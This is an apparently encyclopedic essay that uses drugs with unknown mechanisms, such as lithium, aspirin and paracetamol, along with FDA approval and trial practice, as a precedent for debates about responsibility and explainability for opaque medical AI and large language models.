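# Drugs with unknown mechanisms of action as a precedent for responsibility without mechanistic understanding

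## What an unknown mechanism is, and why it matters to responsibility

A drug's mechanism of action is the chain of molecular and bodily events by which the drug produces its effect. Doctors prescribe quite a few medicines whose mechanism is unknown. Lithium is the usual example. Psychiatrists have treated mania with it since 1949, when the Australian doctor John Cade reported his first cases, and it remains a standard drug for bipolar disorder. The US label for its extended-release tablets, as reproduced in the DrugCentral database, still includes the statement that "the specific biochemical mechanism of lithium action in mania is unknown".

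For more than a century, companies have sold medicines whose workings they could not explain, and regulators and courts have still held them responsible. Some writers on artificial intelligence see this as a precedent for large language models. Nobody can fully explain how these models arrive at their answers, and some people conclude that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm those answers cause. The philosopher Alex John London has used lithium and aspirin in a related argument about medical AI. How far the precedent applies depends on what is missing when a mechanism is unknown and on what responsibility requires.

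The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, requires manufacturers to disclose when a drug's mechanism is unknown. Under its labelling rule, 21 CFR 201.57 (FDA, 2017), the label must have a subsection headed "Mechanism of action" that summarises what is established about the drug's action in humans. If the mechanism is not known, the subsection "must contain a statement about the lack of information". A parallel rule for the labels of older drugs (eCFR) has almost the same wording. In its guidance for companies, *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), the FDA also warns that speculative claims about untested mechanisms may mislead and that companies must avoid them.

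An unknown mechanism should thus be disclosed, but it does not prevent approval. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a review of methods for finding mechanisms, the FDA does not require a known mechanism if the drug is safe and shows some efficacy. However, a company that knows its drug's mechanism well may be able to shorten or skip the middle phase of clinical trials.

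### Levels of understanding

"Unknown" sounds like a blank, but people can understand a drug at several levels, and they can be ignorant at one while knowing a great deal at another:

- Chemical structure: what the substance is, down to the arrangement of its atoms. Chemists knew this about thalidomide, and it warned nobody of the birth defects.
- Absorption and breakdown in the body, or pharmacokinetics: how much of a dose reaches the blood, how long it stays there and which organs remove it.
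- Molecular target: the protein or other molecule to which the drug binds and through which it does its work.
- Pathway: what follows from the binding, from cell to tissue to organ.
- Clinical effect: what happens to the patients who take the drug, good and bad.

The FDA gives structure, pharmacokinetics and clinical studies their own headings on a drug's label, so a manufacturer can report all three even when the mechanism of action is unknown.

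Lithium shows how much can be known about a drug whose mechanism is unknown. It is a chemical element, so its structure is simple, and the kidneys excrete it unchanged. The boxed warning on its label states that toxicity is closely related to the level of lithium in the blood and can occur close to the therapeutic dose, so a doctor must have access to prompt and accurate blood tests before starting treatment. According to the label, lithium also alters the transport of sodium in nerve and muscle cells and changes how nerve cells process catecholamines, a family of signalling chemicals that includes dopamine. Biochemists have found enzymes that lithium inhibits, but they have not settled which of these effects, if any, calms mania. Doctors manage the drug's main danger without that knowledge because toxicity follows the blood level, which they can measure.

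Aspirin's mechanism was at first understood even less, but is now largely known. When Bayer began selling the drug in 1899, chemists knew its structure and doctors knew that it relieved pain, fever and inflammation, but for some seventy years nobody could name its target or pathway. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin and similar drugs stop tissue from making prostaglandins, substances that take part in all three complaints. The drugs do this by blocking the enzyme cyclooxygenase (COX), which comes in more than one form. This mechanism explained the drugs' benefits and also the stomach damage that doctors had noticed well before Vane's work. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard view that the older anti-inflammatory drugs work mainly through the form called COX-2, while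 their side effects on the stomach and gut come from COX-1.

Pharmacologists understand the worst harm of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) better than its benefit. They still disagree about how it relieves pain, but they have known since the 1970s how an overdose damages the liver. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a toxic by-product, which glutathione normally neutralises. A large overdose uses up the glutathione, and the by-product then damages liver cells. This knowledge led to an antidote, acetylcysteine, which helps the liver replace its glutathione. In its guidance, the FDA asks for the mechanisms of serious adverse reactions as well as those of approved uses. The mechanism of harm is arguably more important for questions of responsibility, and readers cannot tell from the phrase "mechanism unknown" alone whether anyone understands that mechanism.

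A drug's mechanism may be called "unknown" even when there are many candidates. *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) discusses dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug approved in 2009. Its label gives the mechanism as "unknown", although the drug has properties of all four standard classes of rhythm drug. One database listed 18 proteins for it and flagged the role of every one as uncertain. An accepted mechanism can also be wrong. Doctors prescribed benzquinamide for nausea, and pharmacologists accepted for years that it acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors. When Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it, they found that it had no substantial activity at either and bound to adrenergic and dopamine receptors instead.

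### How many medicines lack an explanation

It is often said that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues report both figures, but as earlier estimates that they set out to check. The 7% comes from Jürgen Drews's 2000 review. The 18% is the remainder from 2006, when John Overington and colleagues assigned a mechanism-of-action protein to about 82% of FDA-approved drugs.

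The check started with 1,382 approved drugs in DrugBank, a public database, of which 127 had no recorded primary target. The team set aside diagnostic agents, drugs applied to the body's surface, drugs that do not act on a protein and a few very large molecules. That left 78 drugs, or 5.6%, close to Drews's figure. A program compared each drug's structure with those of molecules known to bind to more than 2,500 targets. If a drug resembles a target's known binders much more closely than chance would predict, it probably binds to that target too. Published work confirmed the program's prediction for 19 drugs, and for another 31, a manual search found a plausible target that the program had missed. After an update to DrugBank, only 13 drugs still had no target, about 1%. In a separate list of drugs approved around the world, the share without a target fell from 25% to 4%.

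So most of the missing information was absent only from the databases. For seven drugs, nobody had known it, and the team found it through laboratory tests. One was clemastine, an antihistamine that also suppresses coughs. Its action on histamine explained why it made people drowsy but not why they coughed less. The tests showed that it also binds to sigma receptors, which earlier research had linked to cough.

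The 1% figure counts only targets, however, and in the same paper's words, "demonstrating a target does not demonstrate a mechanism of action". A drug can have a well-supported target but no agreed explanation of how acting on it leads to the patient's recovery. Metformin, the diabetes drug and one of the most prescribed medicines in the world, was among the drugs for which the team could assign no reasonable target.

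Later counts are higher. Santos and colleagues assigned targets from labels and published research, but none where the evidence was inconclusive. *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions* covers new drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2015. The most recent count, Lau and Seifert's *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (2025), sorts the new drugs of 2013 to 2023 by mechanism for both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), with "unclear" as one category.

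| Count | Drugs examined | Unexplained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues | 1,382 in DrugBank | 13 (about 1%) | a sensible primary target |
| Santos and colleagues | 1,669, nearly all FDA-approved | roughly 90 (5%) | a target responsible for the benefit |
| *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions* | 361 new FDA drugs | 61 (17%) | any known target |
| Lau and Seifert, FDA | 583 new drugs | 49 (8%) | a clear mechanism |
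| Lau and Seifert, EMA | 424 new drugs | 12 (3%) | a clear mechanism |

The spread probably comes more from differences in definitions and drug lists than from any change in pharmacology. Lau and Seifert interpret the difference between the two agencies as a sign that the FDA is more willing to accept drugs that nobody fully understands. They may be right, but the two agencies were not judging the same products. Of the FDA's 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms, 32 were approved only by the FDA, and the European list leaves out drugs approved country by country.

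By any of these counts, unexplained drugs are a minority today. That weakens the precedent a little, because a regulator assessing one can draw on experience with many more explained drugs, whereas nobody has an explained general-purpose model (one usable for a very wide range of purposes its developer did not list) to compare with the others. History strengthens the precedent, because for much of the twentieth century a medicine's target was normally unknown. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues note that at least half of all drugs date from a time when researchers tested substances on whole tissues and rarely on isolated proteins.

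### Matthias's argument

An unknown mechanism matters to responsibility only if responsibility depends on understanding. The classic argument that responsibility for machines does depend on understanding them is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). His examples were elevators that learn a building's traffic, a Mars rover that learns to judge terrain, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, and Sony's robot dog. His reasoning is roughly as follows.

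1. A person can rightly bear responsibility for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternative actions.
2. Ordinary machines meet this condition. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the manual hands control to the operator. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible; otherwise the operator is.
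3. (The opacity premise.) A neural network holds what it has learned in a matrix of connection weights that nobody can interpret directly. Its makers can only infer what it has learned from its behaviour on test patterns, and they cannot see what it has failed to learn.
4. A machine that goes on learning in use changes its behaviour in response to surroundings that its maker does not control. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
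5. Human supervision often cannot make up for this, because the machine works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
6. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to bear the responsibility.

Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap. He thinks that giving up the machines isn't realistic, because no simpler technology can do their work, and that we therefore need moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

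Opacity is only one of the ways his programmer loses control. An engineer who could read every weight in the elevator's network on the day of installation still wouldn't know what it would learn from the building's traffic. More transparency would therefore not close the responsibility gap for a machine that keeps learning in use. A large language model, by contrast, usually keeps the same weights between releases. Its behaviour still varies with what users type, but the argument depends more on the opacity premise in this case.

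Medicines give us reason to doubt that opacity means lack of control. Matthias considers whether statistics could restore control and dismisses the idea in a footnote. Even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their optimal performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against error and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". But a clinical trial produces much the same kind of knowledge, such as how many patients in a hundred improve and how many suffer a side effect. If such knowledge could never support responsibility, we would have to conclude that a company that knew how often its drug injured people was no more answerable for the injuries than one that had no idea, which few people would accept.

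Another of his footnotes contains a possible answer. He allows that the elevator's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers in the manual. He sets this aside as "a different point", but for medicines it is close to the main point. Nobody expects a drug company to have foreseen what one tablet would do to one patient. The usual complaint is that the company should not have sold the drug, or should have given a better warning. Whether a responsibility gap remains for AI depends largely on whether it is enough for someone to be responsible for deciding to release a model, or whether someone must also be responsible for the particular thing the model did.

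### Blame, accountability and liability

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the comparison with medicines requires distinguishing moral blame, accountability and legal liability. Moral blame is a judgement that someone acted wrongly and deserves reproach. Accountability means having to answer for a product's effects to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It may depend on fault, but under strict liability the injured person does not have to prove that the defendant was careless.

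If a company tests a drug thoroughly and warns of a rare liver injury, hardly anyone would blame it when a patient suffers that injury. The regulator can still demand reports from the company, change the label or take the drug off the market, and whether the company owes the patient money depends on local rules. Matthias's first premise, that responsibility requires control, is convincing about blame but much less so about answering to a regulator or compensating a patient. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxation and insurance. So a drug company's duty to pay does not refute him on blame, and victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

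Opacity needs a similar division. A developer may be unable to explain how a model's weights produce the range of things it does, or why the model gave a particular answer to a particular person. Either can occur without the other. Engineers who understand little of a model's workings may still trace one false answer to a false sentence in a document that the user supplied. Conversely, the designers of Matthias's elevator know the system's objective and may even be able to prove that its average performance will approach the best possible, but they could not have predicted that it would leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Medicine has the same division. Vane explained how aspirin works, but a doctor may still be unable to tell whether aspirin caused a particular patient's bleeding.

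The levels at which people understand a drug also have rough counterparts in an AI model. Its developer has every weight, much as a chemist has the formula of lithium carbonate, and can measure what the model does on thousands of test questions, but can't explain most of how the weights produce that behavior. Makers of drugs with unknown mechanisms have lacked the same kind of explanation, and have had to rely on trials, reports of harm from patients and doctors, and statistical proof of what caused an injury. The question is whether evidence of that kind can give the developer of a general-purpose model enough knowledge and control to answer for the harm the model does, or whether it was enough for medicines only because of some feature that such models lack.

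## The argument from medicines and the replies to it

The comparison between unexplained medicines and unexplained AI comes mostly from medical ethics, where people disagree about whether doctors may rely on systems whose outputs nobody can explain. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time. Alex John London, the most prominent opponent of requiring explanations, made his argument from medicines in 2019.

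London wrote about systems with a single job, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in a photograph of the retina, or estimating from a medical record how likely a patient is to return to hospital. Whether his conclusion extends to language models depends on how much it relies on the system having a single job.

### London's argument

People tend to trust experts who can explain why their advice is right, as a structural engineer can explain why an arch will hold. A deep-learning system (a neural network with many layers, trained on examples) comes with no such explanation. Its designers give it no theory of the disease, the regularities it picks up may not reflect causes, and nobody can follow how it weighs them. London accepts all of this but replies that much of medicine is in the same position. He considers engineering the wrong standard, because engineers know the causes at work in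 a bridge far better than doctors know those at work in a body.

Medical theories are often false as well as incomplete. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, and half of those that reach the last and largest stage of trials fail there, though presumably their developers had reason to expect them to work. In one large trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol, a form of vitamin A, to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing more cancer and dying at a higher rate.

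London's two best examples concern breast cancer. Surgeons long preferred the radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Later, oncologists treated advanced breast cancer with doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy the bone marrow, then returned marrow they had taken from the patient beforehand. They reasoned that a much larger dose would kill more of the tumour, and this theory failed too. In both cases doctors had a plausible explanation and harmed patients by acting on it.

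London concludes that the result of a rigorous trial is often more certain than the theory meant to explain it, so testing should come before explanation. Researchers can run a deep-learning system on cases whose answers they already know and count how often it is right, just as a trial can show that a drug works without showing why. If the opaque system is more accurate than the readable one, a doctor who insists on the readable one will miss diagnoses and order needless tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) later used the phrase against London's own side of the debate.

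The breast cancer cases are good evidence against acting on an untested theory, but weaker evidence against wanting an explanation as well as a test. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between explanation and testing a false dichotomy. They argue that thorough evaluation should be the default, and that how much explanation a tool needs is a separate question that depends on its use.

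London's examples also concern theories of disease, while the critics of black boxes mostly want to know how a device works. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a study of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the models relied on text markers in the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders. The researchers could see that this was a fault without relying on a disputed theory of Covid-19, and the accuracy scores had not revealed it.

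### The pneumonia model and the restriction to tested tasks

The best-known example used to argue for readable models comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The neural network was the most accurate, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and whose weight for asthma they could correct by hand.

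London thinks this is the wrong lesson. The network correctly estimated a patient's chance of dying under standard care. The mistake would be to use that estimate to predict who would die without care. Correcting the weight for asthma would not fix this, because every patient's outcome reflects treatment that the data don't record. The hospital needed to understand which judgements the data could support, test the system on those judgements, and use it only for them.

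This is persuasive about how to fix the problem, but less so about how anyone discovers it. Caruana's team knew about the asthma problem because a simpler, rule-based model trained on the same data had learned the pattern in a form people could read. A trial of the network as a triage tool might also have revealed the error, but by harming patients in the trial. Cinà and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on anyone.

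London therefore accepts opaque systems only with safeguards. Regulators should limit each system to specific tasks for which its accuracy has been tested, much as they approve a drug for stated medical conditions. Developers should name those tasks, discourage likely uses that they have not tested, and look for circumstances in which the system becomes inaccurate. They should test the system on several datasets and then compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Auditing should continue after release.

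In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) develop these conditions further. They start from earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who held that a drug trial tests a molecule together with a dose and schedule, a kind of patient, and an outcome measured over a certain time. The further a doctor moves from that combination, the less the trial supports the prescription. Ratti and Zuchowski propose that developers of AI systems assemble corresponding information about the data and conditions under which a system works, how well it performs and for which groups of people, and what it is for.

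On the last item, they borrow the distinction between effect and purpose from the philosophy of technology. An electric screwdriver's effect is to turn screws, while its purpose on a given day may be to hang a painting. The pneumonia network's effect was to sort patients by risk, and its purpose was triage. An evaluator who knows only the effect can't tell whether the system suits its purpose.

Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that transparency is "redundant", because their method manages the risks of an opaque system without making it less opaque. Their examples don't quite support this. Their list of useful evidence includes explanation tools that show when a model has relied on irrelevant parts of an image. They also discuss a program that appeared to recognise cancers from traces of microbial DNA with 95% to 100% accuracy. Other researchers overturned the result because much of the supposedly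 microbial DNA was probably human. One warning sign was that the program's cancer "signatures" included microbes never before reported in people. A critic could notice this only by knowing which microbes the program used, which is far less than a full account of its workings but more than a record of inputs and scores.

London's comparison with medicines assumes an approved use, which a general-purpose model does not have. On his terms, nobody is entitled to rely on such a model until someone has chosen a task and tested the model on it. A hospital could test a language model on drafting discharge letters and then use it for that without understanding how it works, but the test would not entitle a nurse to ask the same model about a dose. The test would also do little to justify the developer's decision to offer the model to the public for uses that nobody has listed. The developer could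 meet London's conditions by naming certain uses and discouraging the rest, but it would then be selling something closer to a collection of special-purpose tools.

### Validation or explanation

Holm (2023) named the two sides in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a black-box device's output if the device has passed the safety and reliability standards for drugs and other medical devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified only if she is offered an explanation that lets her understand why the device produced that output. London holds a version of the Validation View. Others have reached it through different arguments, and some of them make weaker claims than he does.

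The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, writes that "[w]e already accept black boxes in medicine" and mentions electroconvulsive therapy, which works well against severe depression though nobody knows how. His point is mainly about what doctors tolerate. Cinà and colleagues reply that this tolerance may be a problem and that it varies from tool to tool. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because hospitals want someone in charge who knows how it can fail.

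Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, specifically criticised the explanations that software attaches to individual outputs. A typical example is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that counted most towards the result. Holm points out that the map shows where the system found something important but not what it found there, and that doctors will tend to assume it was whatever they would have noticed themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on testing across many different populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not fare worse. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also warn against requiring explanations of this kind, which they say provide "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable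 AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma took their model from computer simulations rather than drugs. In a 2021 paper that Grote summarises, they name four grounds for believing an opaque system: validation, checks that it still works when conditions change, its record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They accept that transparency could be a further safeguard. Grote finds the proposal promising but too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma formally define a reliable system as one more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a poor predecessor would count as reliable.

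FDA officials have also made the comparison with drugs. Pink Sheet's *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem* reports on a 2024 meeting about AI in drug development, where one official compared opaque models with SSRI antidepressants. These drugs are known to block the reuptake of serotonin, but on how this relieves depression she said, "We have no clue". The agency's commissioner at the time, Robert Califf, had offered a similar analogy. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy at the agency, said that a model need not be explainable and denied that the FDA forbids large language models, but she wanted to know what data the developer had used and why it had chosen a particular technique.

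These officials were talking about models that companies use while developing a drug, when other evidence is usually available to check the output. Their colleague Hussein Ezzeldin said an unexplained model would be "a hard pill to swallow" if it were the only evidence, but he might view it differently if its output agreed with data the company already had. Ordinary users of language models often have no such data to check the answers against.

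### What a doctor can tell the patient

Holm accepts that a tested system may give a doctor good reason to think that its output is right, but he objects that this isn't enough for a shared decision. Evidence-based medicine, as its proponents define it, combines research evidence with the doctor's expertise and the patient's values. To weigh the options together, doctor and patient need the reasons for a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. Holm borrows an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. It lists the likely side effects but doesn't indicate why this option should work better for her than the others. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but that doesn't seem enough to act on.

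In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, first published in 2019, Sparrow and Hatherley concede that if only medical outcomes matter, the opacity of AI is no different from other gaps in medical knowledge. But they argue that medicine also involves relations between people, and that an opaque system can leave patients without answers to key questions about their treatment.

The comparison with drugs is weakest for systems that rank treatments. A psychiatrist who proposes lithium can't say how it works, but she can give her reasons for proposing it: the diagnosis, the trial results for patients like this one, and the drawbacks of the alternatives. A system that ranks treatments does part of her job, and its opacity hides those reasons. Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who calls the comparison with lithium "inapt" on similar grounds, since a doctor knows which factors led her to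 prescribe the drug.

They are not persuaded. They answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in a system's training data, much as she would with the people in a drug trial, and can assess how its developers built and tested it. From this she can tell whether the system's record applies to her patient, but not why it ranks one operation above another. Their stronger reply is that many critics write as if the doctor had only the AI to go on. If she treats the ranking as one opinion among several, she can still give reasons of her own. Grote shares the concern about shared decisions but doubts that explanations tailored to patients would solve the problem. He would have doctors or consent forms explain how the system functions in general, because interpreting charts and statistical summaries would burden patients too much.

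Holm limits his claim to decisions that depend on what the patient values, and he allows that tested accuracy may be enough for others. Cinà and colleagues suggest, for example, that software that speeds up the reconstruction of medical images may need no explanation. The complaint about ersatz understanding also applies to the reasons a language model gives in plain words when asked. Those reasons seem to meet Holm's requirement easily, but they may sound convincing without being what produced the answer.

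### Accuracy and benefit

Hatherley and colleagues object to the inference that an accurate system will benefit patients. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it properly, and people respond to an algorithm's advice differently from a colleague's. Experts are especially prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. This tendency is stronger when they have seen the system make a mistake or find it opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand and use might therefore save more lives than a more accurate one that they ignore. In 2023, Hatherley and colleagues also pointed to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate systems had improved patients' health.

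London can answer much of this, because he also wants trials that measure patients' outcomes and not just test scores. If doctors distrust a black box and patients do worse as a result, such a trial will show it. The objection is stronger against people who treat benchmark results as sufficient evidence. It also matters before any trial, when a developer must choose which of two systems to build and can compare only their accuracy.

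Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Hatherley and colleagues discuss, argues that simple models often match deep networks on structured data such as lab results, and that readable models are easier to improve. Where she is right, a doctor who prefers the readable model loses no accuracy, and the charge of lethal prejudice fails. Grote is more doubtful, because nearly all the recent breakthroughs in medical AI had come from deep learning. The disagreement doesn't yet affect language models, because nobody has built a readable model that can do the same work. The realistic alternatives to an opaque language model are a person, a narrower tool or nothing.

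### Whether the results carry over

Grote's own objection is that test results for AI systems often don't hold in new settings. Researchers often claim that a drug's effect will be as large in ordinary practice as in a trial, provided that the trial included all the relevant kinds of patient. An AI system, by contrast, may fail in another hospital in the same city because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to test the system and those it handles in use. A different camera, another way of labelling data or an older population can be enough to cause failure. Grote's example is a system that, during development, detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists did. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many photographs that the system could not grade.

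The staff could at least see that failure, whereas a system that gives wrong answers on unfamiliar cases may do so for some time before anyone notices. If results for AI systems do carry over less well than results for drugs, London's restriction has to cover places and equipment as well as tasks, and a hospital can't rely on another hospital's trial of a system as much as it could for a drug.

Grote mentions in a footnote that philosophers of science dispute how far the results of drug trials apply outside the trial. Cinà and colleagues cite a large literature on trials whose patients do not resemble those in ordinary practice. London adds that doctors constantly have to guess how a patient's age or other illnesses will change the effect of a treatment. So the difference between drugs and neural networks is probably one of degree. It still seems real, because two patients' bodies have a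 great deal in common even when nobody knows which shared feature makes the drug work, while a network may have learned to depend on the camera that took the images.

Distribution shift is also a better argument for more testing than for explanation, because a system with a sensible-looking explanation can still be wrong. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to work in new places. Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor generalisation is a fault in an algorithm and its training data, and that careful readers can detect this fault if developers document their work.

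Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, objects that an AI system may change after it is tested. A drug's mechanism is constant even if nobody knows what it is, and the lithium in a tablet today is the same element that Cade used. Some AI systems keep learning after approval, so test results from last year's version may not apply to this year's. Even a system with a fixed algorithm may search different databases from day to day. Stier offers his paper as a warning rather than an empirical finding, but the point fits language models quite well, because companies often replace one version with another and many models search the web before they answer.

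Stier also argues that success in a population of patients can't establish that a system will help the next individual, and that this gap becomes dangerous when nobody understands the algorithm. But every drug trial leaves the same gap. Knowing a drug's mechanism often doesn't narrow it, though it sometimes does, for example when a test can show whether a patient's tumour carries the drug's target.

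### Use, trust and accountability

"We do not need to understand it" can mean that people may justifiably use a system they don't understand, that they may trust it, or that someone can be held accountable for it. London, Ghassemi and colleagues, and Durán and Jongsma argue mainly for the claim about use. They hold that sufficient testing can justify a doctor in relying on an output she can't explain. The replies narrow this claim without refuting it. It holds best for a fixed system doing a tested task in conditions like those of the test, when the decision doesn't depend on the patient's values.

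The question of trust adds less to the argument than it seems to. Holm distinguishes relying on something that works from trusting a person's motives. Since a machine has no motives of the right kind, he thinks most questions about trusting AI are really about whether using it is justified. London makes accuracy the central concern in securing trust. Whether people will trust a tested black box is an empirical question, and algorithm aversion suggests that some doctors won't.

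London argues least for his claim about accountability. He accepts that explanations help people hold experts to account for avoidable errors, but claims that limiting systems to tested tasks promotes accountability even when the reasons for their success remain unclear. This is plausible up to a point, since a regulator can penalise a company that promotes an untested use or a hospital that adopts one. But it leaves open who is accountable when a hospital uses a tested system exactly as directed and a patient is harmed.

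Ghassemi's view of explanations is more favourable here than the phrase "false hope" suggests. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of her talks, explanations can and should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Accountability depends on this work. Babic and colleagues doubt that after-the-fact explanations support accountability, but someone could share that doubt and still think accountability requires a better kind of understanding. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) holds that people can address the ethical problems of using a black box without solving the technical problem of opening it.

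In hospitals, professional guidance consistently leaves responsibility with the clinician. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) argues that this becomes ethically strained when the clinician has no realistic way to question the AI's output. It cites a study in which some expert pathologists, working under severe time pressure, abandoned their own correct assessments for the AI's wrong ones. Holding clinicians responsible does little to prevent further errors if they cannot tell when to overrule the system. The developer is better placed to prevent them, but none of these papers sets out what a developer would have to know about a model to be responsible for it.

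## Showing that a drug works without knowing how

Before a company can sell a drug in the United States, it has to show the FDA that the drug works for a stated use and is safe enough for that use. Almost all of the evidence concerns what happens to the people who take the drug.

### From the laboratory to approval

Researchers first test the substance on cells and isolated proteins, then on animals, usually of at least two species. They want to learn how it spreads through the body, which organs it damages and at what dose. The company developing the drug uses the doses that animals tolerate to calculate a much lower first dose for people. It sends these results to the FDA and may begin human trials if the agency does not object within 30 days.

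The trials usually come in three phases:

- Phase 1: between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug at rising doses. Researchers measure how much reaches the blood and what side effects appear.
- Phase 2: up to several hundred patients take it. The company looks for signs that it helps and chooses a dose.
- Phase 3: some 300 to 3,000 patients take either the drug or a comparison treatment, often a placebo. The FDA mostly bases its decision on these "pivotal" trials.

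A company can complete every step without knowing the drug's mechanism. Knowing it helps the company choose which substance to try and which organs to watch, but the company can observe toxicity in rats and recovery in patients without it. Lithium treatment even came from a wrong theory. John Cade suspected that a poison circulating in the body caused mania. While testing this idea, he injected guinea pigs with a lithium salt, noticed that they became placid, and went on to try lithium on patients. Psychiatrists kept using lithium after they dropped the theory because later trials supported its use. In one of the first of these trials, in 1954, Mogens Schou and colleagues in Denmark tossed a coin to decide whether some of the patients would get lithium or a placebo.

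Until 1962, US manufacturers had to show only that a new drug was safe. That year, in response to the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. According to the definition quoted in *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, this evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and must allow experts to conclude that the drug does what its maker claims when used as labeled. The definition does not require the maker to explain how the drug produces its effect.

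The FDA applied the new standard to the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of the ineffective ones for decades, presumably with some idea of why they should work.

### Why random assignment can stand in for an explanation

A doctor who gives a new drug to ten patients and sees seven recover can't tell how many would have recovered without it. Comparing them with ten untreated patients helps only if the two groups were alike at the start, and they often aren't, because doctors may reserve a new drug for the sickest patients or for those strong enough to tolerate it. Researchers can correct for the differences they know about, but to correct for all of them they would need a complete list of what affects recovery, and nobody has such a list for most diseases.

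Random assignment lets researchers test whether a drug works without knowing how it works. Suppose a computer randomly picks five of ten patients to receive a drug, and the other five receive a placebo. All five on the drug recover and none of the others do. If the drug does nothing, those five would have recovered whatever they took, and the computer happened to pick exactly them. There are 252 ways to choose five people from ten, so the chance of picking those five is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. This calculation depends only on how the computer assigned the patients, so it is the same whether the drug's mechanism is known, as with penicillin, or unknown, as with lithium.

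Statisticians apply the same reasoning to larger and messier trials. They calculate the p-value, the probability that a drug with no effect would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. Researchers also keep patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug, because expectations can affect how patients feel and how doctors judge them. FDA rules require trials to be designed so that reviewers can separate the drug's effect from placebo effects, biased observation and changes in the disease that would have happened anyway.

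A trial's result is an average for the dose, patients and outcome that the researchers tested. The drug may have harmed some patients while helping more, and a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 will usually not show up. If a doctor wants to use the drug for children, or for a related disease, she needs either another trial or some reason to think that the drug will act in the same way, which knowledge of its mechanism can provide.

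### One trial or two

By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would do at least as well less than 2.5% of the time. If companies ran one trial each on 10,000 useless drugs, about 250 would pass. If each drug had to pass two independent trials, its chance of passing both would be 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, so about 6 would pass. Prasad and Makary give the same two figures in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) and explain that with two trials "one must be lucky twice". Makary was then FDA commissioner, and Prasad ran the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products.

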